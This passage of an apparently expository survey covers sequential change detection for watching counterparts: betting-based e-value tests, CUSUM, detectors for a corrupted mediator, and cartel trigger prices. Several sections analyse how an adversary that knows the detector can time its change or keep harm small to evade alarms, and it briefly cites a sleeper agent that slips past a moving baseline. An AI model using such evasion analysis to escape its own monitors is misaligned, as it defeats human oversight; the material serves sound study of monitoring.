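where λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, the money grows by 25% if the alternative would have earned 0.5 more and shrinks by 25% if it would have earned 0.5 less. Because X averages at least zero at equilibrium, the factor averages at most 1, and the gambler cannot expect to gain.

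The factor 1 − λX is an e-value, a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. A large value is therefore evidence against the hypothesis. The likelihood ratio f1(X)/f0(X) in CUSUM is also an e-value, but it requires a distribution for the changed behaviour, while 1 − λX requires only the payoffs.

After t rounds, the gambler's money is the running product

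M_t(λ) = (1 − λX_1) × (1 − λX_2) × ... × (1 − λX_t).

The best λ depends on η, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the alternative. Gauthier and colleagues prove that λ = η gives the fastest growth in the worst case, but the observer seldom knows η. They therefore spread the initial unit evenly over all values of λ from 0 to 1 and add up the results:

M_t = ∫ M_t(λ) dλ, from λ = 0 to λ = 1.

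Bets of the wrong size can lose only their own share of the money, while those close to the right size grow and soon make up most of the total. The observer keeps one such total for each action of each player and raises the alarm when any of them reaches

b = (total number of actions) / α,

where α is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm.

### A limit on false alarms for the whole relationship

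To see why this threshold works, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the money reaches b. The game is fair or unfavourable at equilibrium, so the average amount at the end is at most 1. If the gambler reaches b with probability p, that average is at least p × b, so p is at most 1/b, which is Ville's inequality. With m actions and b = m/α, each bet ever reaches the threshold with probability at most α/m, so the probability that any of them does is at most α.

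The limit holds however long the relationship lasts and however often the observer checks. CUSUM guarantees only an average run length and will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. The equilibrium test with α = 0.05 has at least a 95% chance of never raising one, so its average run length is infinite. This is valuable when a single false accusation would end the relationship.

If a player has a profitable alternative from the first round, Gauthier and colleagues prove that the expected detection time is at most

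12 × (ln b + ln(4/η) + ln 1.5) / η².

For two players with two actions each and α = 0.05, the threshold is 4/0.05 = 80. For a gain of η = 0.5, the bound is 48 × (4.38 + 2.08 + 0.41), or about 330 rounds.

The actual time is usually much shorter. For a gain of 0.5, in the least favourable case X is −1 in 75% of rounds and +1 in the other 25%. A bet with λ = 0.5 then adds 0.75 ln 1.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5 = 0.131 to the log-evidence per round on average and needs at most 37 rounds on average. The mixture over λ needs roughly 40. If the alternative would have earned exactly 0.5 more in every round, the mixture reaches 80 in round 15.

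### Who sets off the alarm

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the method on a game with two players and two actions each. They allowed a 20% probability of a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 20, and used a single small bet of λ = 0.05. When both players followed the equilibrium, only 3 of 300 runs of 4,000 rounds produced a false alarm. Larger bets sped up detection but raised the false alarm rate closer to the limit, reaching 15.3% at λ = 0.4. In one case with a gain of 0.1, the ideal λ was about 1.67, above the permitted maximum of 1. The worst-case choice of λ = η would have been far too small in that case, because the player's action usually matched the alternative and the bet rarely lost.

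They also tested a version that lowers the thresholds when several deviations occur together. It raises the alarm if one total reaches m/α, if two each reach half of that, if three each reach a third, and so on. This limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged deviations that are false, to α. If every player is at equilibrium, all flags are false, so the probability of any alarm is still at most α. An observer who only wants to know whether someone has left the equilibrium therefore keeps the same limit on false alarms. In the two-player game, with two weak deviations worth about 0.03 each, this version was 1.15 times as fast on average and never slower.

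The advantage was greater in rock-paper-scissors with 20 players, each scored by their average result against all the others. Fifteen players chose each move a third of the time, as the equilibrium requires, and five played rock in 60% of rounds. The table gives the average detection time over 200 runs. In the versions with screening, the observer used the first 50 rounds to pick the 10 most suspicious of the 60 combinations of player and move, then tested only those on later rounds.

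| Method | All 60 combinations | 10 combinations after screening |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on any false alarm | 2,025 rounds | 1,438 rounds |
| Limit on the false discovery rate | 1,248 rounds | 802 rounds |

Most of the alarms pointed to the 15 players who had not changed. When some players overuse rock, everyone else could earn more by playing paper. The strategies in the experiment imply that an unchanged player would gain 0.053 per round by switching to paper, while a player who overuses rock would gain 0.042. Gauthier and colleagues consider this result correct because the test is meant to detect whether a player has a profitable alternative, not whether that player has changed. But an observer who retaliated against the flagged players would mostly punish players who had not changed.

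The test can also miss players who secretly coordinate, because it checks only whether a player would gain by always playing one particular action. Players in a coarse correlated equilibrium may coordinate their moves, but none would gain by switching to a single fixed action, so they pass.

### When cooperation looks like a deviation

An equilibrium of a single round may be the opposite of the behaviour the observer wants to protect. In the prisoner's dilemma from the worked example, the payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5 become 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 after rescaling. If both players cooperate, each earns 0.6 but could have earned 1 by defecting, so X is −0.4 in every round. With a threshold of 80, the test raises an alarm in round 19 if both players always cooperate, but never raises one if both always defect.

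AWESOME has the same limitation, because the payoffs of a single round do not include any punishment that defection may bring later.

In Gauthier and colleagues' extension to stochastic games, the players' moves affect both their payoffs and the situation they face next. If the situation includes the previous moves, a policy can be a strategy such as tit-for-tat. Testing directly for equilibrium would be impractical, because the observer would need to know how the rest of the game would have gone after every alternative move. The observer can instead test whether a player still follows a known policy. For each move, the observer divides its probability under a suspected alternative by its probability under the known policy, then multiplies these likelihood ratios together. The threshold for the product is the number of players divided by α.

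This is Wald's sequential test applied to changing situations. It loses the main advantage of the payoff test, because the observer again has to describe the deviation. Averaging the product over several possible deviations makes the choice of description matter less. If the true deviation has weight w in the average, the threshold on its log-evidence rises by only ln(1/w).

In a small grid version of soccer, an attacker played an equilibrium policy but mixed in a timid one that seldom moved towards the goal. In another game, a predator that should have moved at random sometimes chased its prey, and the observer did not know how often. In both games, detection time was roughly proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the deviating policy's share of the mixture, so halving that share roughly quadrupled the delay. Gauthier and colleagues scaled the theoretical curve for soccer to match the last measurement,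 so the comparison supports the predicted rate of increase but cannot confirm the predicted number of rounds.

They also had to add 5% random play to the soccer equilibrium, because the original policy gave some moves zero probability and a single such move would have made the likelihood ratio infinite. An observer of a real counterpart similarly has to give accidental moves some probability, or the first accident will look like proof of defection.

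### Players who are still converging

The payoff test requires the observer to know what every alternative would have earned. In a matrix game the observer can read this from the payoff table, but a firm watching a rival's prices would need a model of how customers would have responded to other prices.

The proofs also assume that play is independent and identically distributed from round to round, but the limit on false alarms holds without this assumption as long as no alternative is profitable on average in any round, given what has happened before. Players can therefore switch between equilibria without making the bets favourable, although a detector whose baseline is a fixed distribution of moves might raise an alarm.

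Players who are away from equilibrium because they are still learning can set off the alarm. Since 1 + x is never greater than e^x, the gambler's money cannot exceed e^R, where R is how much more the player would have earned so far by always using the alternative. The alarm therefore cannot come before R reaches ln b, which is 4.38 for a threshold of b = 80. A player who finds a good response before missing that much will not trigger it. One who misses 0.5 per round for 15 rounds sets off the alarm, even if it is learning honestly and would have found the better action in round 16.

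Some learners never settle on fixed strategies. Gauthier and colleagues note that if all players use no-regret learning, which ensures that no fixed action would have done much better over the whole record, their average play converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium. However, their play in individual rounds may keep cycling. If an alternative would have earned one point more in nine rounds in a row, the test raises an alarm, even though the next nine rounds might have reversed the difference.

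An observer can allow for imperfect play by adding a tolerance ε to X, so that the bet gains on average only if the alternative is better by more than ε. The bets must then stay below 1/(1 + ε) to keep the factor from becoming negative. A counterpart can exploit this tolerance, because the bets will not detect a lasting deviation that improves its average payoff by less than ε. The tolerant baseline in the worked example had a similar weakness.

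### Starting a new bet every round

Gauthier and colleagues assume that any deviation is present from the start. If it begins later, the gambler may have lost most of the money by then. Suppose a player's action earns 0.2 more than the alternative in each of the first 1,000 rounds and 0.5 less in every round after that. None of the bets is ahead until the deviation has lasted more than 400 rounds, because the alternative doesn't have the higher total over the whole record until then. The alarm comes about 485 rounds after the deviation begins, compared with 15 if the deviation had been present from the start.

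The compliance test has the same weakness. For the prisoner's dilemma partner who normally defects in 5% of rounds, the logarithm of the product falls to about −495 after 1,000 normal rounds. If the partner then starts to defect in 50% of rounds, the test needs about 600 more rounds to reach a threshold of 20. CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting to zero.

E-detectors apply the same remedy to e-values. As Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe them, the gambler starts a separate game with a new unit of money at every observation. The detector then follows either the total across all these games or the largest amount in any one of them. For a single λ, the total for the equilibrium test has a simple update:

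new total = (old total + 1) × (1 − λX).

The gambler's argument from the first section still applies, because the games are fair or unfavourable at equilibrium. So if the observer raises the alarm when the total reaches γ, the average run length is at least γ. With m totals, one for each action, the observer can keep this bound by setting each threshold at mγ.

This gives up the limit on false alarms over the whole relationship, because the gambler keeps adding money and some game will usually succeed by luck if play continues long enough. The observer can keep that limit by shrinking the stakes over time so that they never total more than one unit, for example by having the gambler put 1/(j(j + 1)) into the game that starts in round j. The table compares the three methods for the player above, with four actions in total and a deviation that begins after 1,000 compliant rounds.

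| Stakes | Guarantee on false alarms | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| One unit before the first round | At most a 5% chance of ever raising one | About 485 rounds |
| Shrinking stakes that add up to one unit | At most a 5% chance of ever raising one | At most 52 rounds |
| One unit every round (e-detector) | Average run length of at least 1,000 rounds | At most 26 rounds |

With an e-detector, the limit of 26 rounds does not depend on how long the player complied before deviating. With shrinking stakes, the delay grows with the logarithm of that time, as it does for the restarted Bayesian detector. If the deviation began after a million compliant rounds instead of 1,000, the limit would rise by about 35 rounds. With a single initial stake, the delay would exceed 400,000 rounds.

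For most continuing relationships, shrinking stakes or an e-detector is therefore better than a single product. Shrinking stakes suit an observer who cannot tolerate even one false alarm, while an e-detector suits one who can recover from occasional false alarms and wants to react quickly.

### Learning what to bet on

The gambler can also learn from past observations, because a bet remains fair as long as the gambler chooses it before seeing the next one. Zhou and colleagues use this to monitor text and images, which can change in too many ways to list in advance. At each step, their method looks for a difference between older and newer observations and bets that the next observation will show it too.

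These bets are fair only if the observer knows how often the feature occurs under the baseline. Zhou and colleagues estimate this frequency from a calibration set of observations made before the change. They prove that the guarantee on the average run length holds in the limit as the calibration set grows. In their tests, 30 calibration observations were enough to control false alarms well.

In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. A language model proposed yes-or-no questions about the reviews, and the detector bet on the answers. The detector soon found the right question and was only slightly slower than one built with knowledge of the actual shift. Another detector looked for ambience from the start but was surprisingly slow using a fixed numerical measure of similarity in meaning, which suggests that knowing what will change does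 not help much if the observer measures it badly.

Zhou and colleagues also monitored clinical notes drafted by an AI system, together with the doctors' edits, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive detectors caught the change faster than the fixed ones. Here, bets on numerical representations of the whole text did better than bets on the language model's questions, probably because the update had changed the structure of the notes.

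The proofs assume that observations are independent and follow one constant distribution before the change, so a counterpart that is still learning would make the calibration set outdated. The equilibrium test does not need a calibration set, because X by definition averages at least zero in equilibrium.

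## A counterpart who knows it is being watched

In most of the experiments described so far, the timing and size of the change did not depend on the detector. A counterpart that understands the detector can choose both. If the observer uses CUSUM, the counterpart gains very little by choosing the timing but can gain a great deal by choosing the size.

### An opponent that picks the moment

Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, gave a second proof of Moustakides's 1986 theorem by treating detection as a game. The observer picks a detector, and the opponent picks the change point after seeing the observations so far. Yakir (1997), in *A Note on Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, describes CUSUM as the observer's minimax rule in this game, meaning it does best against the opponent's most damaging choice of change point.

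If the observer knew the random mechanism behind the opponent's choice, it could find the best detector with Bayes' rule, as in Shiryaev's version. Ritov's proof constructs a mechanism against which CUSUM is the best detector. In the form that Kazari and colleagues use, the change begins only when the evidence against the counterpart is at its weakest. CUSUM takes longest to detect a change that begins at that point, so neither side can gain by choosing differently. *A note on Ritov's Bayes approach to the minimax property* (Beibel, 1996) extends the construction to continuous observation.

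Lorden's measure of delay suits an opponent that sees the observations and uses them to time the change (see the first section). Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, warns that simulations with an arbitrarily timed change favour detectors designed for changes that do not depend on the observations. This warning applies to several experiments above, including those in which an opponent switched halfway through a game and a sleeper agent activated at step 400.

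With CUSUM, the advantage of timing a change can be small. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the sum averages about 0.35 while the partner follows the baseline. A partner that waits until the sum is zero therefore gains less than half a round over one that changes at a random moment. Without the reset to zero, timing would matter far more, as it did for the compliance test in the previous section.

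### A mediator that may be corrupted

In Ritov's model, the opponent chooses only when the change happens, while Kazari and colleagues also let the opponent choose the new behaviour. In their game, players receive recommendations from a mediator, such as a map service that suggests routes to drivers. The mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying a recommendation while the others obey theirs.

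Their first example extends the game of Chicken to three actions (A, B and C) per player. The table gives the equilibrium probability of each combination and the payoff to Player 1.

| Player 1, Player 2 | Probability | Payoff to Player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | 1/3 | 9 |
| C, C | 1/4 | 7 |
| A, B | 1/36 | 6 |
| B, B | 1/36 | 5 |
| C, A | 1/3 | 3 |
| B, A | 1/36 | 1 |

Player 1 earns 6.08 points per round on average. When the mediator recommends C, the other player chooses A with probability 4/7 and C with probability 3/7. Obeying then earns 4.71 points on average, while switching to A would earn 3.86 and switching to B 2.29.

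At some point, an adversary may take control of the mediator and start drawing recommendations from another distribution to harm Player 1, the victim. The victim keeps obeying, sees only its own payoffs, and must use them to decide when to raise an alarm, which ends the game. The mediator is the counterpart, and the equilibrium distribution of the victim's payoffs is the baseline.

The victim's cost depends on whether the alarm comes before or after the attack begins:

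cost of a false alarm = C − payoffs earned before the alarm,

cost of a detected attack = payoff lost during the attack − payoffs earned before it.

C is a fixed penalty for a false alarm, and the payoff lost in a round is the equilibrium average minus what the victim received. The adversary tries to maximise this cost and the victim tries to minimise it, so the game is zero-sum. ε is the adversary's minimum average harm per round, from the first section, and it determines how small a change the detector must be able to find.

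### Why harm leaves evidence

The adversary cannot lower the victim's average payoff without changing the distribution of payoffs, and this leaves evidence. Let ū be the average payoff under the baseline, and suppose the victim gives each payoff U the score

s(U) = θ(ū − U) − k,

where θ is a positive number that the victim chooses. The constant k is the logarithm of the baseline average of e^(θ(ū − U)), which makes the average of e^s equal to 1 under the baseline. The gambler's argument from the first section therefore applies. A CUSUM detector that adds up these scores and has a threshold of ln γ has an average run length of at least γ.

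Under the baseline, the average score is −k. If the adversary lowers the average payoff by L, the average score becomes θL − k, regardless of how the adversary brings the loss about. For small θ, k is approximately θ²σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The best choice is then θ = L/σ², which gives about

L²/(2σ²)

units of evidence per round. The KL divergence between the attacked and normal payoffs can't be lower than the average score. Halving the harm therefore reduces the minimum evidence to about a quarter.

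Kazari and colleagues prove that, for each level of harm, one distribution reaches this minimum exactly. These distributions form a one-parameter family, and the score above is the log-likelihood ratio of a member against the baseline. A defender can therefore build a detector from the family without guessing which recommendations an adversary would change.

In the Chicken example, payoffs have a standard deviation of 2.64 points. For a harm of 0.5 points per round, θ is 0.0706 and k is 0.0176, so each round of the attack adds 0.0177 to the sum on average. A single payoff of 3 adds 0.20, and a payoff of 9 subtracts 0.22. Since each occurs in a third of normal rounds, the victim needs a long record to notice that payoffs of 3 have become slightly more common.

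### A detector for unknown harm

A CUSUM detector designed for the minimum harm reacts too slowly to larger harm. With a threshold of ln 50,000 = 10.82, a detector designed for a harm of 0.5 points per round would need 32 rounds to raise an alarm, even if the victim earned only 1 point in every round. Because that payoff normally has a probability of 1/36, a detector designed for such a severe attack would need only four rounds.

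Kazari and colleagues combine detectors for all levels of harm from ε upwards, using Lorden's method for an unknown change. The victim runs the CUSUM for the minimum harm and also adds up its payoffs over the last round, the last two rounds, the last three and so on. The detector raises an alarm if the total for any of these windows falls below that window's own lower limit. The number of windows needed is roughly the first-order delay for the minimum harm, or about 600 in the Chicken example with a threshold near 10.8.

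Lorden's theorem from the first section implies that this generalised CUSUM is asymptotically optimal for every member of the family. The victim needs extra evidence because it doesn't know the harm in advance, but the extra amount grows more slowly than ln γ.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The two main theorems differ in who commits first. In the first theorem, the adversary chooses its attack and the victim then picks the best detector for it. The adversary may use any fixed distribution that causes at least the minimum harm. Kazari and colleagues prove that the largest total loss it can guarantee comes from the least detectable attack that causes exactly the minimum harm. The generalised CUSUM is then asymptotically a best reply. A more damaging attack leads to a smaller total loss because the victim detects it sooner.

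In the second theorem, the victim commits to a detector and the adversary responds. The generalised CUSUM gives the lowest cost that the victim can guarantee, but only if the adversary chooses from the family of least detectable distributions. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who knows the detector might cause a higher cost with a distribution outside this family, so their guarantee is incomplete in the case that matters most when the counterpart is strategic.

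Monitoring the scores narrows this gap. Suppose every round of an attack lowers the victim's score by at least 0.5 points on average, whatever form the attack takes. The CUSUM for the minimum harm then gains at least 0.0177 per round. With a threshold of 10.82, it raises an alarm after at most about 630 rounds on average, even if the adversary knows the detector and adjusts its attack.

Both theorems hold only in the limit, as the penalty for a false alarm grows without bound. In the model, the penalty that corresponds to a given threshold is

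C = ū × average run length + ε × delay for the minimum harm.

In the Chicken example, an average run length of 50,000 rounds corresponds to a penalty of about 304,000 points, as much as the victim would earn in 50,000 normal rounds. A victim with a smaller penalty would choose a lower threshold, and the theorems are less informative about how well the detector performs at lower thresholds.

### The Chicken game and the roads of Sioux Falls

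Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in the Chicken game with a minimum harm of 0.5 points per round. They simulated 1,000 episodes of up to 100,000 rounds for each of four attacks. Three attacks came from the family of least detectable distributions, with parameters that imply average losses of about 0.50, 0.64 and 0.71 points per round. The fourth used a random distribution that caused at least the minimum harm.

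The delay grew with the logarithm of the average run length, as the theory predicts. At an average run length of 50,000 rounds, the attack with the minimum harm went undetected for about 500 rounds on average, and the victim lost just under 250 points. It would have earned about 300,000 points in 50,000 normal rounds. The other attacks, including the random one, did less damage. These results are encouraging, but an adversary who searched for the detector's weaknesses would be a harder test than a random distribution.

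The first-order formula gives a delay of 610 rounds for the same attack, about a fifth too long. The formula uses a threshold that guarantees an average run length of 50,000. The simulation needed only a lower threshold to reach a measured average of 50,000, as in the prisoner's dilemma example.

The second experiment used a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network, with 24 nodes and 76 edges. Each of 528 players chose among five routes for moving goods between two points. Travel time on each road depended on its traffic. There are 5^528 possible combinations of routes, too many to compute a correlated equilibrium directly, so Kazari and colleagues used a no-regret learning algorithm to find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, the weaker condition from the previous section.

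Kazari and colleagues chose one player as the victim and sorted its payoffs into 1,000 levels. On a rescaled payoff scale, the victim earned an average of 4.77 per round, and the minimum harm was 0.1. They ran 1,000 episodes of 10,000 rounds for each attack. They report that the detector found the attacks promptly and limited the damage, although the range of run lengths was too narrow to show the logarithmic growth in delay. Their settings imply about 0.009 units of evidence per round for the least detectable attack, which gives a first-order delay of roughly 950 rounds at an average run length of 5,000.

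The experiment suggests that the method can work in a large game, because the victim needs to model only its own payoffs, not the routes of 527 other players. It does not test how well the detector works while players are still learning, because the players had learned their routes before monitoring began and everyone followed the mediator's recommendations during the test.

### The most an observer can lose

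As the first section showed, subtler defection does more total damage before detection. For a harm of L per round, the first-order formula puts the total loss at about

L × ln γ / (L²/(2σ²)) = 2σ² ln γ / L.

This formula assumes that the relationship continues until the alarm. The next table gives the loss in the Chicken game for an average run length of 50,000 rounds. It uses the exact minimum evidence for each level of harm, and a detector designed for that level. The last column limits the relationship to 500 rounds.

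| Harm per round | First-order delay | Loss if play continues until the alarm | Most lost in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 37 rounds | 75 points | 75 points |
| 1 point | 153 rounds | 153 points | 153 points |
| 0.5 points | 610 rounds | 305 points | 250 points |
| 0.25 points | 2,430 rounds | 607 points | 125 points |
| 0.1 points | 15,100 rounds | 1,510 points | 50 points |

If the relationship has no end, the smallest harm in the table does the most damage. Over 500 rounds, however, a harm of 0.1 points per round can take at most 50 points from the victim, even if nobody detects it. Kazari and colleagues therefore advise considering the length of the relationship when choosing the minimum harm and the false-alarm rate. In their 500-round example, a minimum harm of 0.5 points per round suits a victim who can tolerate losing 250 points, about 8% of its expected earnings.

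The detector does little to limit the loss in that example. Even without a detector, a victim losing 0.5 points per round can lose at most 250 points in 500 rounds. The detector is useful mainly against more harmful attacks. A victim losing 2 points per round would lose 1,000 points in 500 rounds without a detector, compared with about 75 with one.

CUSUM also limits the loss from an attack that varies from round to round. Before an alarm, the scores from any run of n consecutive rounds must add up to less than h. The victim's total shortfall over those rounds, compared with its normal average, is therefore less than

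(h + kn) / θ.

With a threshold of 10.82 and the detector designed for 0.5 points per round, this comes to 153 points plus about 0.25 points per round. Over 500 rounds, the victim can fall at most 278 points short before the alarm, plus up to 6 more in the round that triggers it. Without a detector, the victim would fall 2,540 points short if an adversary held it to 1 point per round. The 278-point limit does not depend on what the adversary knows about the detector or how it times its attack.

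The limit still grows with the length of the relationship, because a detector designed for a certain harm tolerates about half that amount indefinitely. For a longer relationship, the observer should design the detector for a smaller harm. With the best choice of θ for N rounds, the limit is approximately

σ√(2N ln γ).

The victim's total earnings over N rounds vary by chance with a standard deviation of σ√N, and at an average run length (γ) of 50,000 the limit is about 4.7 times that standard deviation. For a fixed γ, the limit grows with the square root of N, while earnings grow in proportion to N. Over 500 rounds, the limit is about 275 points, or 9% of normal earnings. Over 50,000 rounds, with γ raised to five million to keep the chance of a false alarm near 1%, the limit is about 3,300 points, or 1% of normal earnings.

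The first-order delay formula is unreliable for very small harm. For a harm of 0.05 points per round, it gives a delay of about 60,000 rounds, which is longer than the average time to a false alarm. Under the classical law, the delay grows with the logarithm of that average time. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley prove that this law fails when the change shrinks as the limit on false alarms tightens, and that the delay can then grow in proportion to the average time itself (*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, 2025; *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, 2026). An observer should therefore decide what harm it can tolerate before making its false-alarm limit very strict.

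These limits on loss require a fixed and correct baseline. A moving baseline would fall with the victim's payoffs, as happened with the slow sleeper agent. But with a fixed baseline, another player's learning can cause a false alarm. If Player 2 in the Chicken game ignored the mediator and chose at random in more than about 14% of rounds, the victim's average payoff would fall by more than 0.25 points. The CUSUM for a harm of 0.5 would then climb steadily towards an alarm, even though the mediator was still honest.

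The adversary in this model also loses nothing from detection except the chance to continue, whereas a firm that cheats on a cartel may face a price war.

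## Price wars in cartels: alarms that bring punishment

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to restrict output and keep prices high. Each member could earn more by secretly selling extra while the others hold back, so the agreement lasts only if cheating leads to a loss later. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how firms can impose that loss when they cannot see one another's output. In their model, the cartel carries out the punishment even after false alarms, which the firms know are false.

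### The trigger price

In the model, the market price depends on the firms' total output and on random shifts in demand that no firm observes directly. A low price may mean that a rival has overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, which serves as the threshold. While the price stays above it, they keep output low. When the price falls below it, they all switch to Cournot output, the amount that earns each firm the most in the current period given what the others produce. This price war lasts a fixed number of periods, regardless of prices during it, and then the firms cooperate again.

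A firm that produces more than its share raises its current profit but also the risk of a price war. The cartel sets the agreed output, the trigger price and the length of the war so that the gain from a small increase in output equals the expected loss, and no firm has a reason to cheat. Because every firm can work this out, each attributes a low price to weak demand rather than to cheating by a rival, and every price war in equilibrium is therefore a false alarm.

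The firms still fight the price war because each firm's output during it is the best response to the others' output, so none gains by stopping early. If the firms ignored low prices because everyone had always behaved well, overproducing would no longer carry a risk, and firms would start doing it.

### Three rounds of punishment

An invented example, with original calculations, shows the size of these effects. Two firms each earn 3 points per round if both cooperate. A firm that cheats earns 5 in that round, and each firm earns 1 per round during a price war. The discount factor, δ, is 0.95, so a point in the next round is worth 0.95 points now. Permanent cooperation without price wars would be worth 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60 points to each firm. The probability of an alarm is a = 0.05 if both firms cooperate and b = 0.5 if one cheats.

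Let V be the value of the relationship to a firm at the start of a cooperative round, and V_p its value at the start of a price war of T rounds. Then

V = 3 + δ[(1 − a)V + aV_p],

V_p = (1 + δ + ... + δ^(T−1)) + δ^T V.

Cheating once earns 2 extra points and raises the probability of a price war by b − a. Honest play is the better choice if

δ(b − a)(V − V_p) ≥ 2.

With these numbers, a price war deters cheating only if it reduces a firm's value by at least 4.68 points. Two rounds of punishment reduce it by only 3.57, so a firm still gains by cheating. Three rounds reduce it by 5.02, which is enough.

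The false alarms lower the value of cooperation from 60 points to about 55, and the firms spend about 13% of rounds in price wars that nobody provoked. Without the trigger, both would cheat and earn 1 point per round, and the relationship would be worth 20 points, so the threat of a price war gains them about 35 points even with the false alarms.

### Stricter and looser triggers

To compare triggers, suppose that the price varies from round to round with a normal distribution and that cheating lowers its average by 1.64 standard deviations. A trigger set 1.64 standard deviations below the average when no one cheats then gives the two probabilities above. A lower trigger causes fewer false alarms but misses more cheating, so the price war has to be longer. The table gives the shortest price war that deters cheating.

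| Alarm after honest play | Alarm after cheating | Length of price war | Value of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | 26 rounds | 59.4 points |
| 1% | 25% | 6 rounds | 58.1 points |
| 5% | 50% | 3 rounds | 55.2 points |
| 10% | 64% | 3 rounds | 51.5 points |
| 20% | 79% | 3 rounds | 45.9 points |

Rare, long price wars do better here than frequent, short ones. If the punishment is only just long enough, the expected loss from false alarms is 2a/(b − a) points per cooperative round, or

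2 / (b/a − 1).

The loss depends only on b/a, the likelihood ratio of an alarm. CUSUM would add the logarithm of this ratio to its running sum after each alarm. Under a normal distribution, the ratio grows as the trigger price falls, so the lowest prices are the best evidence of cheating.

A price war can take away no more than the whole gain from cooperation, so even a permanent one would not deter cheating if alarms were too rare. This would be the case if honest play set off an alarm in only 0.05% of rounds and cheating in only 5%. Deterrence also fails once honest play sets off an alarm in about 44% of rounds, because cooperation is then worth too little to protect.

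Choosing a low trigger also relies on knowing how often very low prices occur. If the 0.1% in the first row were really 1%, the 26-round price wars would reduce the value of cooperation to about 55 points, no better than with the 5% trigger.

A counterpart that is still learning causes a worse problem. Suppose its experiments raise the probability of an alarm in an honest round from 5% to 15%, while cheating still sets off an alarm half the time. Three rounds of punishment then no longer deter cheating, because honest firms also face frequent price wars. Deterring cheating now takes six rounds of punishment, and the value of cooperation drops to about 43 points.

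A cartel can also reduce the temptation to cheat by producing somewhat more than a monopoly would. Near the monopoly output, a small increase hardly reduces joint profit, and when cheating is less tempting, price wars can be shorter or rarer. Green and Porter cite a result by Porter that the best trigger-price cartel generally produces above the monopoly level.

### The railway cartel of the 1880s

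The standard test case is the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain and other freight east from Chicago. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used 328 weeks of data from 1880 to 1886 to ask whether the cartel's prices reflected switches between collusion and competition. According to Ruud's teaching data set *shipping cartel*, the data include an index of the prices that member firms reported to the cartel, a record of when the Great Lakes were open to cargo steamships, and reports in the trade magazine *Railway Review* of when the firms were colluding.

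Changes in demand and costs could also lower prices, so Porter could not treat every fall in price as a price war. He estimated a model of demand and of how the firms set prices, in which the industry could be in either a collusive or a competitive state. He then tested and rejected the alternative that the industry never switched states and that changes in demand and costs explained everything.

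Green and Porter describe a hypothetical industry whose parameters roughly match Porter's railway estimates. In each collusive week it has a 2.5% chance of entering a price war, which lasts ten weeks. Collusion therefore lasts 40 weeks on average, and the industry has about one price war a year. If nobody cheats, every price war is a false alarm, so the cartel's average run length is 40 weeks and it spends about a fifth of its time punishing innocent members.

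These estimates come from a simplified model in which the week's price does not itself cause the switch. Green and Porter calculate that about one observation in fifty would not fit the simplification. If all of those observations ended up among the price-war weeks, they would make up 10% of those weeks and could seriously bias the results. Green and Porter therefore call Porter's study only presumptive evidence for their theory.

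Rejecting the model without switches also does not show why the switches happened. Weak demand could have led to low prices, as in Green and Porter's theory, but so could actual cheating or changes that made collusion harder. Ellison's (1994) *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* re-examined the same cartel with several dynamic models. It compared Green and Porter's theory with one by Rotemberg and Saloner, in which firms see demand and lower prices in booms, when cheating is most tempting. The estimates gave some support to Green and Porter. The paper also explored whether members had secretly cut prices, in which case some of the alarms would have been correct.

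Other economists point to seasonal competition from steamships, which could run only when the lakes were free of ice, so the cartel could see a fall in demand coming. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, argue that firms that foresee a large and lasting fall in demand cannot sustain full collusion even before it arrives. They link rate cuts to the number of weeks until the lakes opened, as well as to demand shocks and new entrants. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, added spot and future grain prices in Chicago and New York to Porter's model. They found that mark-ups followed the expected demand cycle and that mistaken expectations about grain prices triggered instability. The mark-up finding suggests that some price changes were planned adjustments, while the instability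 caused by mistaken expectations is close to Green and Porter's idea of a false alarm.

Debt may also have mattered. *The JEC Revisited* compares the heavily indebted railways with a cartel of express companies, all of them creditors, that had no breakdowns in the same period. The comparison covers only two cartels, but it suggests that a firm in need of cash may discount future profits so heavily that the threat of a price war no longer deters it. The studies leave little doubt that the railway cartel's conduct changed over time, but they do not establish what share of its price wars were false alarms.

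In Green and Porter's model, repeated price wars can be a sign that collusion is working. This matters to regulators because many observers had taken such price wars as a sign that collusion was failing and that no intervention was necessary.

### Reviewing a batch of periods

Green and Porter's firms judge each price on its own, whereas the principal in Radner's *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (1985) accumulates evidence across periods. The principal pays an agent whose effort determines the probability of success in each period, and sees successes and failures but not effort. Radner compares the principal's method with a "statistical quality control chart".

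The principal pays a constant reward for R periods and then counts the successes. If the efficient level of effort succeeds with probability p, the agent passes with at least

Rp − B

successes, where B is a margin for bad luck. A new review then begins. If the agent fails, both sides act only in their short-term interest for M periods before starting again. The agent has a threat too, and responds in the same way for a set time if the principal stops paying the agreed reward.

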